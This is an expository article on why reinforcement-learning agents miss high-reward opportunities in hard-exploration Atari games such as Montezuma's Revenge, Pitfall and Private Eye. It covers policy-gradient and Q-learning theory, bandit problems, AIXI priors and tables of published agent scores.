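# High-reward opportunities that trained agents never discover in hard-exploration games

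## How game-playing agents are trained, and three meanings of "reward maximizer"

In Montezuma's Revenge, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player climbs and jumps through a pyramid of trap-filled rooms. The first thing worth any points is a key in the opening room. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports results for a standard game-playing program trained on the game for 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play. At the end of training, its average score was 0.00 in the ordinary game and 0.02 in a version with slightly unreliable controls.

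The program was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which in 2015 became the first to play a large share of Atari games at about human level. It learns by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which the program acts, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted slightly to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. People often describe programs trained this way as reward maximizers, yet this one collected almost none of the reward available in the game. How puzzling that is depends on what the training does and what "reward maximizer" means.

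### The training loop

A program that learns in this way is called an agent. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which in an Atari game is the picture on the screen, and picks an action, which is a joystick position with or without the fire button. The game then advances, and the training setup returns a new observation and a reward, which is the change in the score. Most steps don't change the score, so their reward is zero. An episode is one game from start to finish.

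The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms work with a discounted sum, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where γ is usually just below 1 and shrinks rewards more the further off they are. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for 37 per cent of its full value, and one a thousand steps away for less than a hundredth of one per cent. Researchers nevertheless evaluate Atari agents on the undiscounted score. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) give a practical reason for training on the discounted sum, which is that agents generally get higher undiscounted scores that way.

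The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps each observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. In modern Atari agents the policy is a neural network, and the agent learns through small changes to the network's weights as it gains experience. The reward gives information only about the action the agent took, so the agent has to try other actions to find out what they would bring. The two main families of algorithm build in this exploration differently.

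Q-learning trains the network to output Q(s, a) for an observation s and an action a. This is an estimate of the discounted return if the agent takes a now and the highest-rated actions from then on. The algorithm compares that estimate with a slightly better-informed one, the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value at the next observation, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. DQN picks the action with the highest predicted value. An agent that always did this would never try actions that its early estimates had ranked low, so during training it takes a random action some small fraction ε of the time, which is called ε-greedy exploration. These random actions occur one at a time during otherwise ordinary play, so they rarely add up to a sustained attempt at something new.

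Policy-gradient methods, such as A3C and PPO, train a network that maps what the agent sees directly to a probability for each action. The agent then samples an action from those probabilities instead of comparing predicted values. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) draws this contrast between mapping directly to actions and predicting values. Each update raises the probabilities of the actions in a stretch of play that turned out better than usual, and lowers them if it turned out worse. The agent explores only through sampling, so it explores less and less as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. To slow this down, designers usually add an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours spread-out probabilities. OpenAI's blog post *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) describes the balance as delicate. An agent whose actions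 are too random makes too many mistakes to reach a high score, while one whose actions are too deterministic stops learning because it no longer tries alternatives.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Much of the evidence about missed reward in games comes from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced in 2013. It wraps an Atari 2600 emulator so that a program can send joystick actions and read the screen and score. The standard research set has about 60 games, though the current documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, lists more than a hundred. Professional designers made these games for people to enjoy, as Castro points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), so no researcher placed the rewards with a learning algorithm in mind.

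Many researchers now regard the ALE as saturated, since some agents reach superhuman scores after less than two hours of play. "Superhuman" here means better than the usual human tester, which is a modest benchmark. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that on a scale where this tester scores 100 per cent, the median human world record is about 4,400 per cent.

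A score in this literature also means little without the settings used to produce it. One such setting is frame skipping, in which the emulator repeats each chosen action for several frames, usually four, so the standard training run of 200 million frames contains only 50 million decisions. The agent normally sees the last four images it received stacked together, because a single image does not show which way anything is moving.

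Another setting changes the reward itself. Point scales vary widely between games, so DQN clips every reward to lie between −1 and 1, which allows one set of learning parameters to be used for all of them. Atari points are whole numbers, so clipping keeps only the sign of each reward. As Castro notes, the agent then can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) similarly object in *First return, then explore* that clipping overemphasises small rewards relative to larger ones. An agent trained on clipped reward is learning to make scoring events frequent and early rather than to maximize the score.

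The original console had no source of randomness, so the same joystick movements always produce the same game. A program can therefore do well by memorizing one good sequence and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues tested such a program, the Brute, which averaged 6,909 in the game Asterix against DQN's 3,501. To make memorization less effective, they proposed "sticky actions", in which the emulator has a 0.25 probability on every frame of ignoring the agent's new choice and repeating the previous action. With sticky actions, the Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 0.25 is the highest probability at which human play-testers noticed no lag. These random repeats are the "slightly unreliable controls" behind the 0.02 in Montezuma's Revenge. They also interfere with any exploit that needs perfectly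 timed input, such as one that Machado and colleagues mention in Q*bert.

Researchers also have to decide when an episode stops. Toromanoff and colleagues found caps of five minutes in some published work and thirty in most of the rest. OpenAI Gym, a widely used software package, stops play at 400,000 frames, a little under two hours. In an easy game such as Atlantis, the agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, and a thirty-minute cap yields about six times the score of a five-minute one. A cap can also make some rewards impossible for any agent to reach, since the human records took several hours of play.

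In most of the games, the player has several lives. DQN's creators ended each training episode when the player lost a life, on the theory that this teaches an agent to avoid dying. Machado and colleagues recommend ending it only when the game is over. The choice matters a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, where one of Bellemare and colleagues' agents averaged 1,127 when training episodes ran to the end of the game and 142.50 when they stopped at each lost life. Castro reports that two popular software libraries end episodes at a lost life by default and two do not. A halfway arrangement records the death as an ending in the agent's memory but lets the game continue. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) found enough of a difference in its experiments to call results obtained that way invalid for comparison.

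Together, these settings can affect scores about as much as the choice of algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, a much-improved version of DQN, with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no life signal. Its median score fell from 4.20 to 2.61 per cent of the human world record, a drop nearly as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules.

### Sparse, deceptive and unfound reward

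In many Atari games, an agent explores enough if it acts with a little randomness. Bellemare and colleagues classify the games by whether local exploration, such as ε-greedy, is enough to find a high-scoring policy. It is enough in Space Invaders but not in Pitfall, a jungle treasure hunt. Pitfall is a hard-exploration game, meaning that near-random play almost never reaches the rewards that matter. Such a game can still offer many small rewards. Ms. Pac-Man, for example, is on their list of hard games, but its rewards are not sparse. Only seven games on the list also have sparse rewards: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture.

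Reward is sparse when it comes only after long sequences of unrewarded actions. To get the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to go down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. OpenAI writes the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of completing each of those five stages, which is far smaller than any one of them. If a reward requires an exact sequence of N actions and each has a fixed probability, the time a random player needs to find it grows exponentially with N. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports about one reward per half a million uniformly random steps.

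Even at that low rate, a purely random player would pick up the key about a hundred times in a standard training run, if those steps are the agent's decisions. But DQN does not play purely at random, and the rewards after the key are hundreds of precise actions apart, according to *Go-Explore* (2019).

Reward is deceptive when a nearby reward or penalty steers learning away from a larger, more distant reward. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate sparse and deceptive rewards with a household robot that has to find its way to a coffee machine. A reward given only on arrival is sparse. A reward for reducing the straight-line distance to the machine is deceptive, because it may lead the robot into a dead end and keep it there. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes a task with easy ways to get small rewards and harder ways that give a skilled player larger ones. DQN settled on the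 easy ones. Penalties can also steer learning away from larger rewards. In Pitfall and Tennis, random play loses far more points than it wins, so the agents that Toromanoff and colleagues describe learn to do nothing, which in Tennis means never serving.

Unfound reward is reward that exists in the game but that the agent never received during training. It depends on the agent and the training run, since one agent may collect treasure that another misses. A reward that the agent received does not count as unfound, even if clipping made it the same size as every other reward. The first key in the run that averaged 0.02 was not strictly unfound either, because an average above zero means the agent sometimes picked it up. A clearer example is the DQN agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained for 50 million frames without any extra reward for novelty. It entered two of the first level's 24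 rooms, so any reward in the other 22 was unfound.

### Optimal, reward-shaped and reward-seeking agents

Sutton and Barto's textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", a line quoted in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) includes among the field's dogmas the "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as the maximization of a reward signal. These ideas make it easy to call the trained agent itself a reward maximizer. That phrase can mean at least three different things, and a toy game shows how they differ.

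Suppose a player starts in a corridor with a coin worth 1 one step to the left and a chest worth 100 thirty steps to the right. The game ends if the player takes the coin or steps back to the left on the way to the chest. A player who moves at random takes the coin in half of all games and reaches the chest in about one in a billion. An agent trained on this game will soon go left every time, leaving the chest as unfound reward.

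An optimal agent collects the most reward the environment allows. The trained agent is not optimal, since it finishes every game with a reward of 1 when 100 was available. A one-line script that always moves right is optimal, although nobody trained it and it contains no representation of reward.

Even in this sense, the best policy depends on how rewards are counted. Castro notes that changing the discount factor γ may change the optimal policy. With γ = 0.99, the chest is worth about 75 from the starting square and the coin is worth 1, so going right is still best. If rewards are clipped, the chest's value falls to about 0.75 while the coin's stays at 1. Going left then maximizes the return the agent trains on, but scores 99 fewer points in the game.

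A reward-shaped agent is one whose habits grew stronger through the rewards it received. The trained agent fits this definition exactly, since rewards for stepping left made it more likely to step left. The definition describes the agent's history and leaves open what, if anything, the agent now pursues.

A reward-seeking agent chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. We can't tell whether the trained agent is reward-seeking just by watching it go left, because habit would look the same. Suppose a display above the coin showed the coin's value throughout training, then dropped to 0 afterwards. An agent that understood the display and went left for the reward would stop, while one that went left out of habit, or something like a taste for coins, would continue. An agent can also be reward-seeking without reward-shaping. For example, a planning program with a hand-drawn map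 of the corridor that omitted the chest would go left for the reward without any training.

*Reward is not the optimization target* makes this last distinction by behaviour. By its definition, an agent rewarded for eating pizza is a reward optimizer if it would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward, even if nothing inside it explicitly represents reward. The essay considers only policy-gradient training and argues that trained agents are not, in general, reward optimizers, but this claim is disputed. In slides on natural agents, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on reward, that it supply update signals and that it be an optimization target.

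The distinction applies differently to the two families of algorithm. A Q-learning agent chooses its action by comparing predicted returns, so in a thin sense it acts on an expectation of reward by design, even when the prediction is out of date. A policy-gradient agent doesn't use such a prediction when it acts. In the corridor, it steps left with whatever probability training has given that action.

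## Theory: why a reward that is never received teaches nothing, and why even an ideal learner may miss it

In the corridor game, an agent that never reached the chest would train in exactly the same way whether the chest held 100 points or a million. Policy-gradient methods and Q-learning both update the network using the rewards the agent received, so rewards it never reached have no effect. An ideal learner, which reasons correctly about what it might be missing, would consider the possibility of a chest but would still sometimes choose not to pursue the larger reward.

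### Policy gradients when every return is zero

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of policy-gradient algorithms under the name REINFORCE. In the version for whole episodes, the agent plays to the end, receives a single reward r, and changes each weight w in the network by

Δw = α (r − b) Σₜ eₜ

Here α is the learning rate, which scales the change, and b is a baseline that the algorithm compares with the reward r. The term eₜ is the derivative, with respect to the weight w, of the log probability of the action at step t. It gives the direction to move w to make that action more likely. The weight moves in that direction if r is greater than b, and in the opposite direction if r is less than b.

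Later versions often give each action its own multiplier. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, write the update without a baseline as

g = Σₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) Gₜ

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action the agent took and Gₜ is the return from that step onwards. If every reward in the episode is zero, then every Gₜ is zero, every term in the sum is zero, and g = 0. A whole batch of such episodes also gives zero. The weights stay where they were, so the agent plays the next batch with the same policy and the same small chance of reaching the reward. It hasn't even learned to avoid what it just tried.

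This is consistent with a theorem in Williams's paper, which shows that the average update points in a direction that increases expected reward, because the average includes episodes that a training run may never contain. Suppose an agent goes right with probability p at each of 20 junctions and gets 1 point if it goes right at all of them. Its expected reward is p²⁰, which has a slope of about 0.00004 at p = ½. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, the average update equals this slope, but each episode produces an update of 40 with probability 1 in 1,048,576 and an update of zero otherwise.

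Subtracting a baseline b from the return can produce a nonzero update even when the return is zero. If b is 0.5, for example, the agent becomes slightly less likely to repeat the action it just took. But when every return is the same, these changes cancel out on average, and as Kumar and colleagues note, they need not guide the policy towards higher reward. An entropy bonus also changes the weights, but only by pushing the agent back towards random play.

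An agent can even lose a reward it has already found. Kumar and colleagues trained agents to bid in a series of five simulated auctions, where a bid had to exceed 5 to win. The agents started with bids of around 10, so they could win from the beginning. One of the methods was an actor-critic, a policy-gradient algorithm that also learns to predict returns. At one learning rate, all three of its runs improved, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there for the rest of training. Once the bids fall below 5, the agent wins nothing, so its updates give it almost no information about how to recover. Limiting the size of each update kept REINFORCE at a high reward in every run.

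The same thing happens in language model training. In a common method, GRPO, the model writes a group of K answers to one question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If all the answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the group gives no signal. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the probability of this as (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the chance that a single answer is right. With 16 answers per group, nearly one group in five gives no signal when p = 0.1, and almost every group gives none when p is one in a million.

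In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) looked for ways to train a model that never receives a reward. They gave a small language model a network with ten branches, each ten nodes long, and asked it to write out the path from the centre to a named end. The model never produced a correct answer, and neither GRPO-style training nor three methods that seemed better suited to the problem changed that. One of the three, VinePPO, credits each reasoning step according to how much it changes the chance of success. That change is zero when no continuation succeeds from either before or after the step.

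Training succeeded when half of the puzzles were made easier, with five branches of length five. The model received rewards on those, and the skill it gained carried over to the hard puzzles. Easy puzzles with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which was useless with ten. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried scoring steps with a second model that could already solve many of the hard puzzles. The scores were informative about half the time, but the first model still degenerated into repeating characters, so a non-zero signal was not enough. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of puzzle, but GRPO's failure follows from its formula and would occur with any model that never gets an answer right.

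### What the Q-learning theorem requires

Q-learning has a stronger guarantee than policy gradients. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that its estimates converge, with probability 1, to the true value of each action under optimal play. An agent with those values can play optimally by picking the highest-valued action at each step.

Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm makes the change

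Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)]

where b ranges over the actions available in s′. If all the estimates start at zero and every reward so far has been zero, the right-hand side is zero too, and nothing changes. When a reward finally arrives, this rule raises only the estimate for the last action before it. The next time the agent passes through the preceding state, that state's estimate rises a little, and so the value spreads backwards a step at a time. DQN speeds this up by storing its experience and training on it repeatedly, but the store contains only what has already happened to the agent.

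The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. For each pair, the learning rates on successive tries must have an infinite sum, and their squares must have a finite sum. The sequence ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on meets both conditions. The first condition lets an estimate move as far as it needs to from a bad starting value, and the second makes the effect of random variation die away.

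The theorem requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, because each learning rate is below 1 and the rates for each action in each state must sum to infinity. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this condition may seem strong, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one in the random environments they consider.

No finite training run can try every action in every state infinitely often, and in a large game it falls far short. The 128 bytes of memory in an Atari 2600 can hold 2¹⁰²⁴ different contents, a number with 309 digits. Any one game reaches only a tiny fraction of these, but a standard run has just 50 million decisions. Bellemare and colleagues' plain DQN agent never entered 22 of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, so it never tried any action in the states there.

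DQN also replaces the table with a neural network, and Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table. The network estimates values for rooms the agent has never seen by extrapolating from rooms the agent has seen, so these estimates contain no information about rewards that exist only in the unseen rooms.

In a small game where the agent stores its value estimates in a table, ε-greedy exploration tries every action in every state infinitely often, provided that the agent plays forever and can reach every state. Every possible sequence of actions has a nonzero probability, so the agent eventually finds every reward, but this can take impractically long.

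### How long a random search takes

Suppose a game offers two actions at each step and gives a reward only for 20 right choices in a row. A random player succeeds in a given episode with probability (½)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The probability that a million episodes all miss the reward is

(1 − 1/1,048,576)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−0.954 ≈ 0.39

So about 39 per cent of such training runs would end without a single reward. Ten million episodes would almost certainly be enough.

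With 40 choices, the probability of success in one episode falls to about 1 in 1.1 trillion. Over a million episodes, the chance of finding the reward even once is about one in 1.1 million. The player would need about 760 billion episodes to have an even chance of finding it. A hundredfold increase in computing power would make the 20-choice game easy but would barely help here.

Having more actions to choose from makes the search even harder. With the Atari joystick's 18 actions, a random player is less likely to produce a specific sequence of five actions than a specific sequence of 20 choices between two options. The odds are better in real games, because many different joystick movements take the player up the same ladder. The measured rate of reward under random play in Montezuma's Revenge is therefore a better guide to the difficulty of the search than a count of button presses.

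The agent's chance of completing the 20-choice chain also depends heavily on what it already tends to do. If it makes the right choice 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds in about one episode in eight. If earlier training has taught it to prefer the wrong action, and it makes the right choice only 5 per cent of the time, its chance is about 1 in 10²⁶, which is worse than if it had never been trained.

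A reward partway through the game makes an equally large difference. Suppose the 40-choice game also gave a point after the twentieth choice. The agent could find that point in about a million episodes, learn to reach it reliably, and then find the final reward in about a million more. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* explains that when an agent can learn a long sequence in short pieces, the time it needs grows in proportion to the number of actions instead of exponentially. The easier puzzles in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment played a similar role.

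### Discounting and nearby penalties

An agent that finds a distant reward must also value it enough to go back for it. Discounting multiplies a reward s steps away by γˢ, so at γ = 0.99 a reward of 100 is worth less than an immediate reward of 1 once it is more than 458 steps away. At the usual rate of 15 decisions per second, that is about half a minute of play. An agent that knew exactly where a reward that far away was, but could have only one of the two, would still take the immediate one, because that choice maximizes its discounted return. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the limit to about 4,600 steps, or five minutes.

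A nearby penalty can stop the search before the agent learns that there is anything to find. Imagine that stepping right costs 1 point, and that 20 right choices after that lead to a chest worth 100. Standing still costs nothing. Perfect play earns 99 points, but an agent that steps right and then chooses at random can expect to score

−1 + 100/1,048,576 ≈ −0.9999

A policy-gradient agent therefore learns to stand still. As its probability of stepping right falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100, its chance of finding the chest in an episode falls fiftyfold. Q-learning also learns to stand still, because it estimates a value of −1 for stepping right and 0 for standing still. Agents that learn to do nothing in Pitfall are responding to penalties of this kind.

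The agent's conclusion fits the data. Stepping right is a bad idea for a player who will play badly afterwards, unless the chest holds more than a million points. But the agent has no estimate of how well it could do if it learned to play the rest of the game.

One way to get an agent to try new actions is to start with reward estimates that are too high. Williams notes that a learner can safely pick whatever looks best if its estimates are always too optimistic and become more realistic with experience. If every untried action in the example started at 100, an agent using a table would keep trying new ones until it had found the chest or ruled it out, but it would also walk into every hazard in the game at least once.

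### Ideal players and the two-armed bandit

An ideal player doesn't have these limitations. It starts with a probability for each way the game might work, updates those probabilities correctly after every observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward, including the value of what it might learn from them. Economists call this optimal play, but such a player can still collect far less reward than one that already knew how the game worked.

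The standard setting for studying this is the bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. In a simple version with two arms, the safe arm pays 0.5 every round. The unknown arm either pays 1 every round, with probability 0.1, or pays 0 every round. A single try shows which it is.

Always playing the safe arm is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). Trying the unknown arm first, and going back to the safe arm if it pays nothing, is worth

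0.1 × 1/(1 − γ) + 0.9 × γ × 0.5/(1 − γ)

The second amount is larger only if 0.1 + 0.45γ > 0.5, which requires γ above about 0.89. At γ = 0.95, trying the other arm is worth 10.55, against 10 for staying safe. At γ = 0.8, it is worth 2.3 against 2.5, so the ideal player never tries it. The player therefore learns nothing that could change its choice and stays safe in every later round, even though in one case out of ten the other arm would have given twice the reward forever.

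The player in this example maximizes expected reward given what it knows, yet it still leaves reward unfound. A trained agent's failure to find reward therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent is pursuing something else.

An ideal player can also try the better arm and then give it up. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, brought this problem into economics by treating a shop's possible prices as the arms of a bandit. The shop doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price and can find out only by charging it. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, explain that Rothschild asked whether a seller who prices optimally is certain to eventually learn the true demand. The answer is no in general, and with positive probability the seller settles permanently on the worse price.

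Bad luck alone can make an ideal player give up on the better arm. Suppose that the safe arm again gives a reward of 0.5, and that the other arm is equally likely to be good, giving a reward of 1 in 80 per cent of rounds, or bad, giving 1 in 20 per cent. With γ = 0.9, the ideal player starts with the uncertain arm because its average reward is the same and trying it also provides information. The player gives up when losses outnumber wins by two, at which point the probability that the arm is good has fallen to 1 in 17. Even if one more try would reveal for certain whether the arm is good, it would be worth only 4.89, compared with 5 for switching to the safe arm now.

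Playing the safe arm gives no information about the other one, so the player never goes back. Even if the uncertain arm is good, its losses will at some point outnumber its wins by two with probability (0.2/0.8)², or 1 in 16. In those games, the ideal player settles for 0.5 per round when the other arm would average 0.8. A more patient player tolerates more losses before switching and so makes this mistake less often, but with any discount factor below 1 some chance of it remains.

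Later work showed that the problem isn't limited to choices between a few fixed options. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved under general conditions that an ideal player's beliefs settle down, though not necessarily on the truth. McLennan had already found in 1984 that a seller who can charge any price in a range may also stop learning. One of Harrison and colleagues' examples shows how this can happen. The chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1, both formulas give 0.5, so a seller who keeps charging 1 learns nothing about which formula is true, however many customers come.

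Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, show how an ideal player can drift towards beliefs that favour an uninformative action. As the player gets closer to those beliefs, its actions become less informative and its beliefs change more slowly. Steps towards that point can then have more effect than steps away from it. Their proof applies when the discount factor is small enough, and they note that a player who cares a great deal about the future should generally avoid actions that reveal almost nothing. Harrison and colleagues found that two modest changes to a short-sighted pricing rule were enough to keep the seller learning. The expected loss, compared with a seller who knew demand from the start, then stayed below a fixed limit however many customers came. Incomplete learning can therefore often be prevented with little loss by building in some experiments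 that don't look worthwhile at the time.

### AIXI and bad priors

In the bandit examples, the player's starting probabilities were reasonable, and it missed reward because it was impatient. An ideal player can also miss reward because of its starting probabilities. The extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical idealization of a learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives each a starting weight, or prior, and updates the weights as it observes the world. It always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it has served as a theoretical standard for what a general learner could achieve.

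*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that some priors stop AIXI from exploring at all. One of these, the dogmatic prior, can be built around any computable policy, however bad. It assigns a high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever if the agent ever departs from it.

The proof relies on the agent being unable to test this threat without departing from the policy. While the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the normal mixture of environments predict exactly the same observations, so their relative weights never change. Suppose the prior gives the threat 99 per cent and the normal mixture 1 per cent, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1, with values scaled to the same range. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.01, even if it would earn the maximum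 reward at every step under the normal mixture. AIXI will stick to the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying.

With a dogmatic prior, almost any source of reward is enough to keep AIXI from exploring. In one example from Leike and Hutter, an agent has to predict a sequence of ones and zeros and gets a reward for each correct answer. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only every third digit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. In a bandit problem, it can keep AIXI on any arm that gives a positive reward. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own behaviour still converges to the true value, but it learns nothing about the alternatives.

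Leike and Hutter designed these priors to make the agent fail, and they call them unnatural. Their theorem doesn't show that a sensible prior would have the same effect, although nobody has found a principled way to decide which priors are sensible. They also show that in environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, ideal play approaches the best possible performance as long as the agent's horizon keeps growing.

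The usual remedy is to add exploration beyond what the agent calculates to be best. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Leike and Hutter discuss another method, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible under any of the priors they consider. To achieve this, the agent has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In an Atari game, that means losing some lives, which matters little in training.

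### When an ideal player would search

These results justify missing some rewards, but not all. Suppose a player knows that exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 choices leads to a chest worth 100, and that in any game it can take a coin worth 1 instead of searching. It has 1,000 games to play and values later points as much as earlier ones. Searching in the first game gives up a certain coin for a one-in-a-million chance of up to 100,000 points, which is worth about 0.1, so the ideal player takes the coin in every game and never finds the chest.

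The search becomes worthwhile when there are more than about 10,600 games to play. With a million, the ideal player would keep searching almost to the end. It would never repeat a failed sequence, so it would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding the chest, compared with 61 per cent for a player who searched at random. An agent trained by DQN does not calculate whether searching is worthwhile. It keeps no record of which sequences it has yet to try, and it takes random actions at a rate its designers chose, regardless of how many games remain or what it might still find.

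## What agents scored in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye

Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye all have sparse rewards, but players earn points differently in each. The agent MuZero scored 15,300 points in Private Eye and none in the other two games. Ape-X scored 2,500 in Montezuma's Revenge but only 50 in Private Eye.

### Where the points are

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform near the top, with a locked door on either side. A key worth 100 points hangs over a ledge on the left. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and from there to a ledge on the right, then climb down a second ladder to the floor, where a skull rolls back and forth. The player then has to run left, jump over the skull, climb a third ladder and jump for the key. Touching the skull or falling too far costs a life.

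The doors are still locked, so the player has to retrace most of the route. Unlocking a door earns another 300 points, for a total of 400. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) reports that ordinary agents usually fail to leave this room and score 400 or less. The first level has another 23 rooms, with jewels, weapons and more keys. The game has three distinct levels, and those after the third are nearly identical, so a player who survives can keep scoring indefinitely.

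In Pitfall, the player searches 255 jungle screens for 32 treasures. Each is worth between 2,000 and 5,000 points, and together they are worth 112,000. The player starts with 2,000 points and loses 100 for falling down a hole and smaller amounts for bumping into a rolling log. A player that acts at random runs into hazards long before finding any treasure and loses an average of 229 points per game. Standing still loses fewer points, which is why so many agents learn to do nothing.

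Reward clipping makes Pitfall even harder. It counts a 2,000-point treasure as 1 and each fall as −1, so the treasure offsets only one fall instead of 20. An agent that reached a treasure after several falls could still end up with a negative total.

In Private Eye, the player is a detective who drives around a city, finding clues and stolen goods, returning them and then arresting the thief. An agent can pick up about 100 points early on, but nearly all the reward comes from progress on the case, and those rewards are far apart. Two versions of MuZero averaged exactly 100, and two versions of an agent called GDI averaged exactly 15,100. Such round averages suggest that each agent did much the same thing in every game, with MuZero stopping after the early reward and GDI getting one large step further. The average human tester scored 69,571.

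### Scores without exploration bonuses

The agents in the table below explore through random actions or by sampling from their policies, and get no extra reward for reaching new places. Several improve on DQN in other ways. Ape-X gathers experience from 360 copies of the game at once, and R2D2 adds a memory of earlier frames. MuZero learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses these predictions to plan. Dreamer learns from games simulated by its own model, and GDI adjusts how much it explores during training. Rainbow is the improved DQN described earlier, and IMPALA, LASER and Muesli are related to the policy-gradient methods.

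The scores for Ape-X, R2D2 and the original MuZero come from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero. Scores for later versions of MuZero come from *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021). The DQN scores are from *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), and the PPO and Dreamer scores are from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Fan collected the other scores in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021). Test conditions varied, so small differences between rows mean little.

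| Agent | Year | Training frames | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, starting from positions in human games | 2015 | 200 million | 50 | – | 298 |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 200 million | 384 | 0 | 4,234 |
| IMPALA | 2018 | 200 million | 0 | −1.7 | 98.5 |
| Ape-X | 2018 | 22.8 billion | 2,500 | −1 | 50 |
| R2D2 | 2018 | 10 billion | 2,061 | 0 | 5,323 |
| MuZero, original | 2019 | 20 billion | 0 | 0 | 15,300 |
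| LASER | 2020 | 200 million | 0.3 | −0.6 | 96.3 |
| Muesli | 2021 | 200 million | 2,359 | 0 | 10,323 |
| MuZero, with sticky actions | 2021 | 200 million | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| MuZero, with sticky actions and a new network and optimizer | 2021 | 200 million | 2,500 | 0 | 100 |
| GDI-I³ | 2021 | 200 million | 3,000 | 0 | 15,100 |
| PPO, as retrained for comparison with Dreamer | 2023 | 200 million | 2,368 | – | – |
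| Dreamer | 2023 | 200 million | 1,852 | – | – |
| *Random player* | | | 0 | −229 | 25 |
| *Average human tester* | | | 4,753 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| *Human world record* | | | 1,219,200 | 114,000 | 101,800 |

The original MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. The 2,500 listed for it on public leaderboards comes from a 2021 version with a newer network design and a different optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. Ape-X averaged exactly 2,500.00, so the two agents may well have been collecting the same few rewards in every game. A score of 2,500 is well above the first room's 400 points, but only about 0.2% of the human record.

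Agents have improved in Montezuma's Revenge. In 2016, *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* reported that in some Atari games, no published method had learned anything. Most of the later agents in the table score between about 1,850 and 3,000, and none of them reaches the average tester's 4,753.

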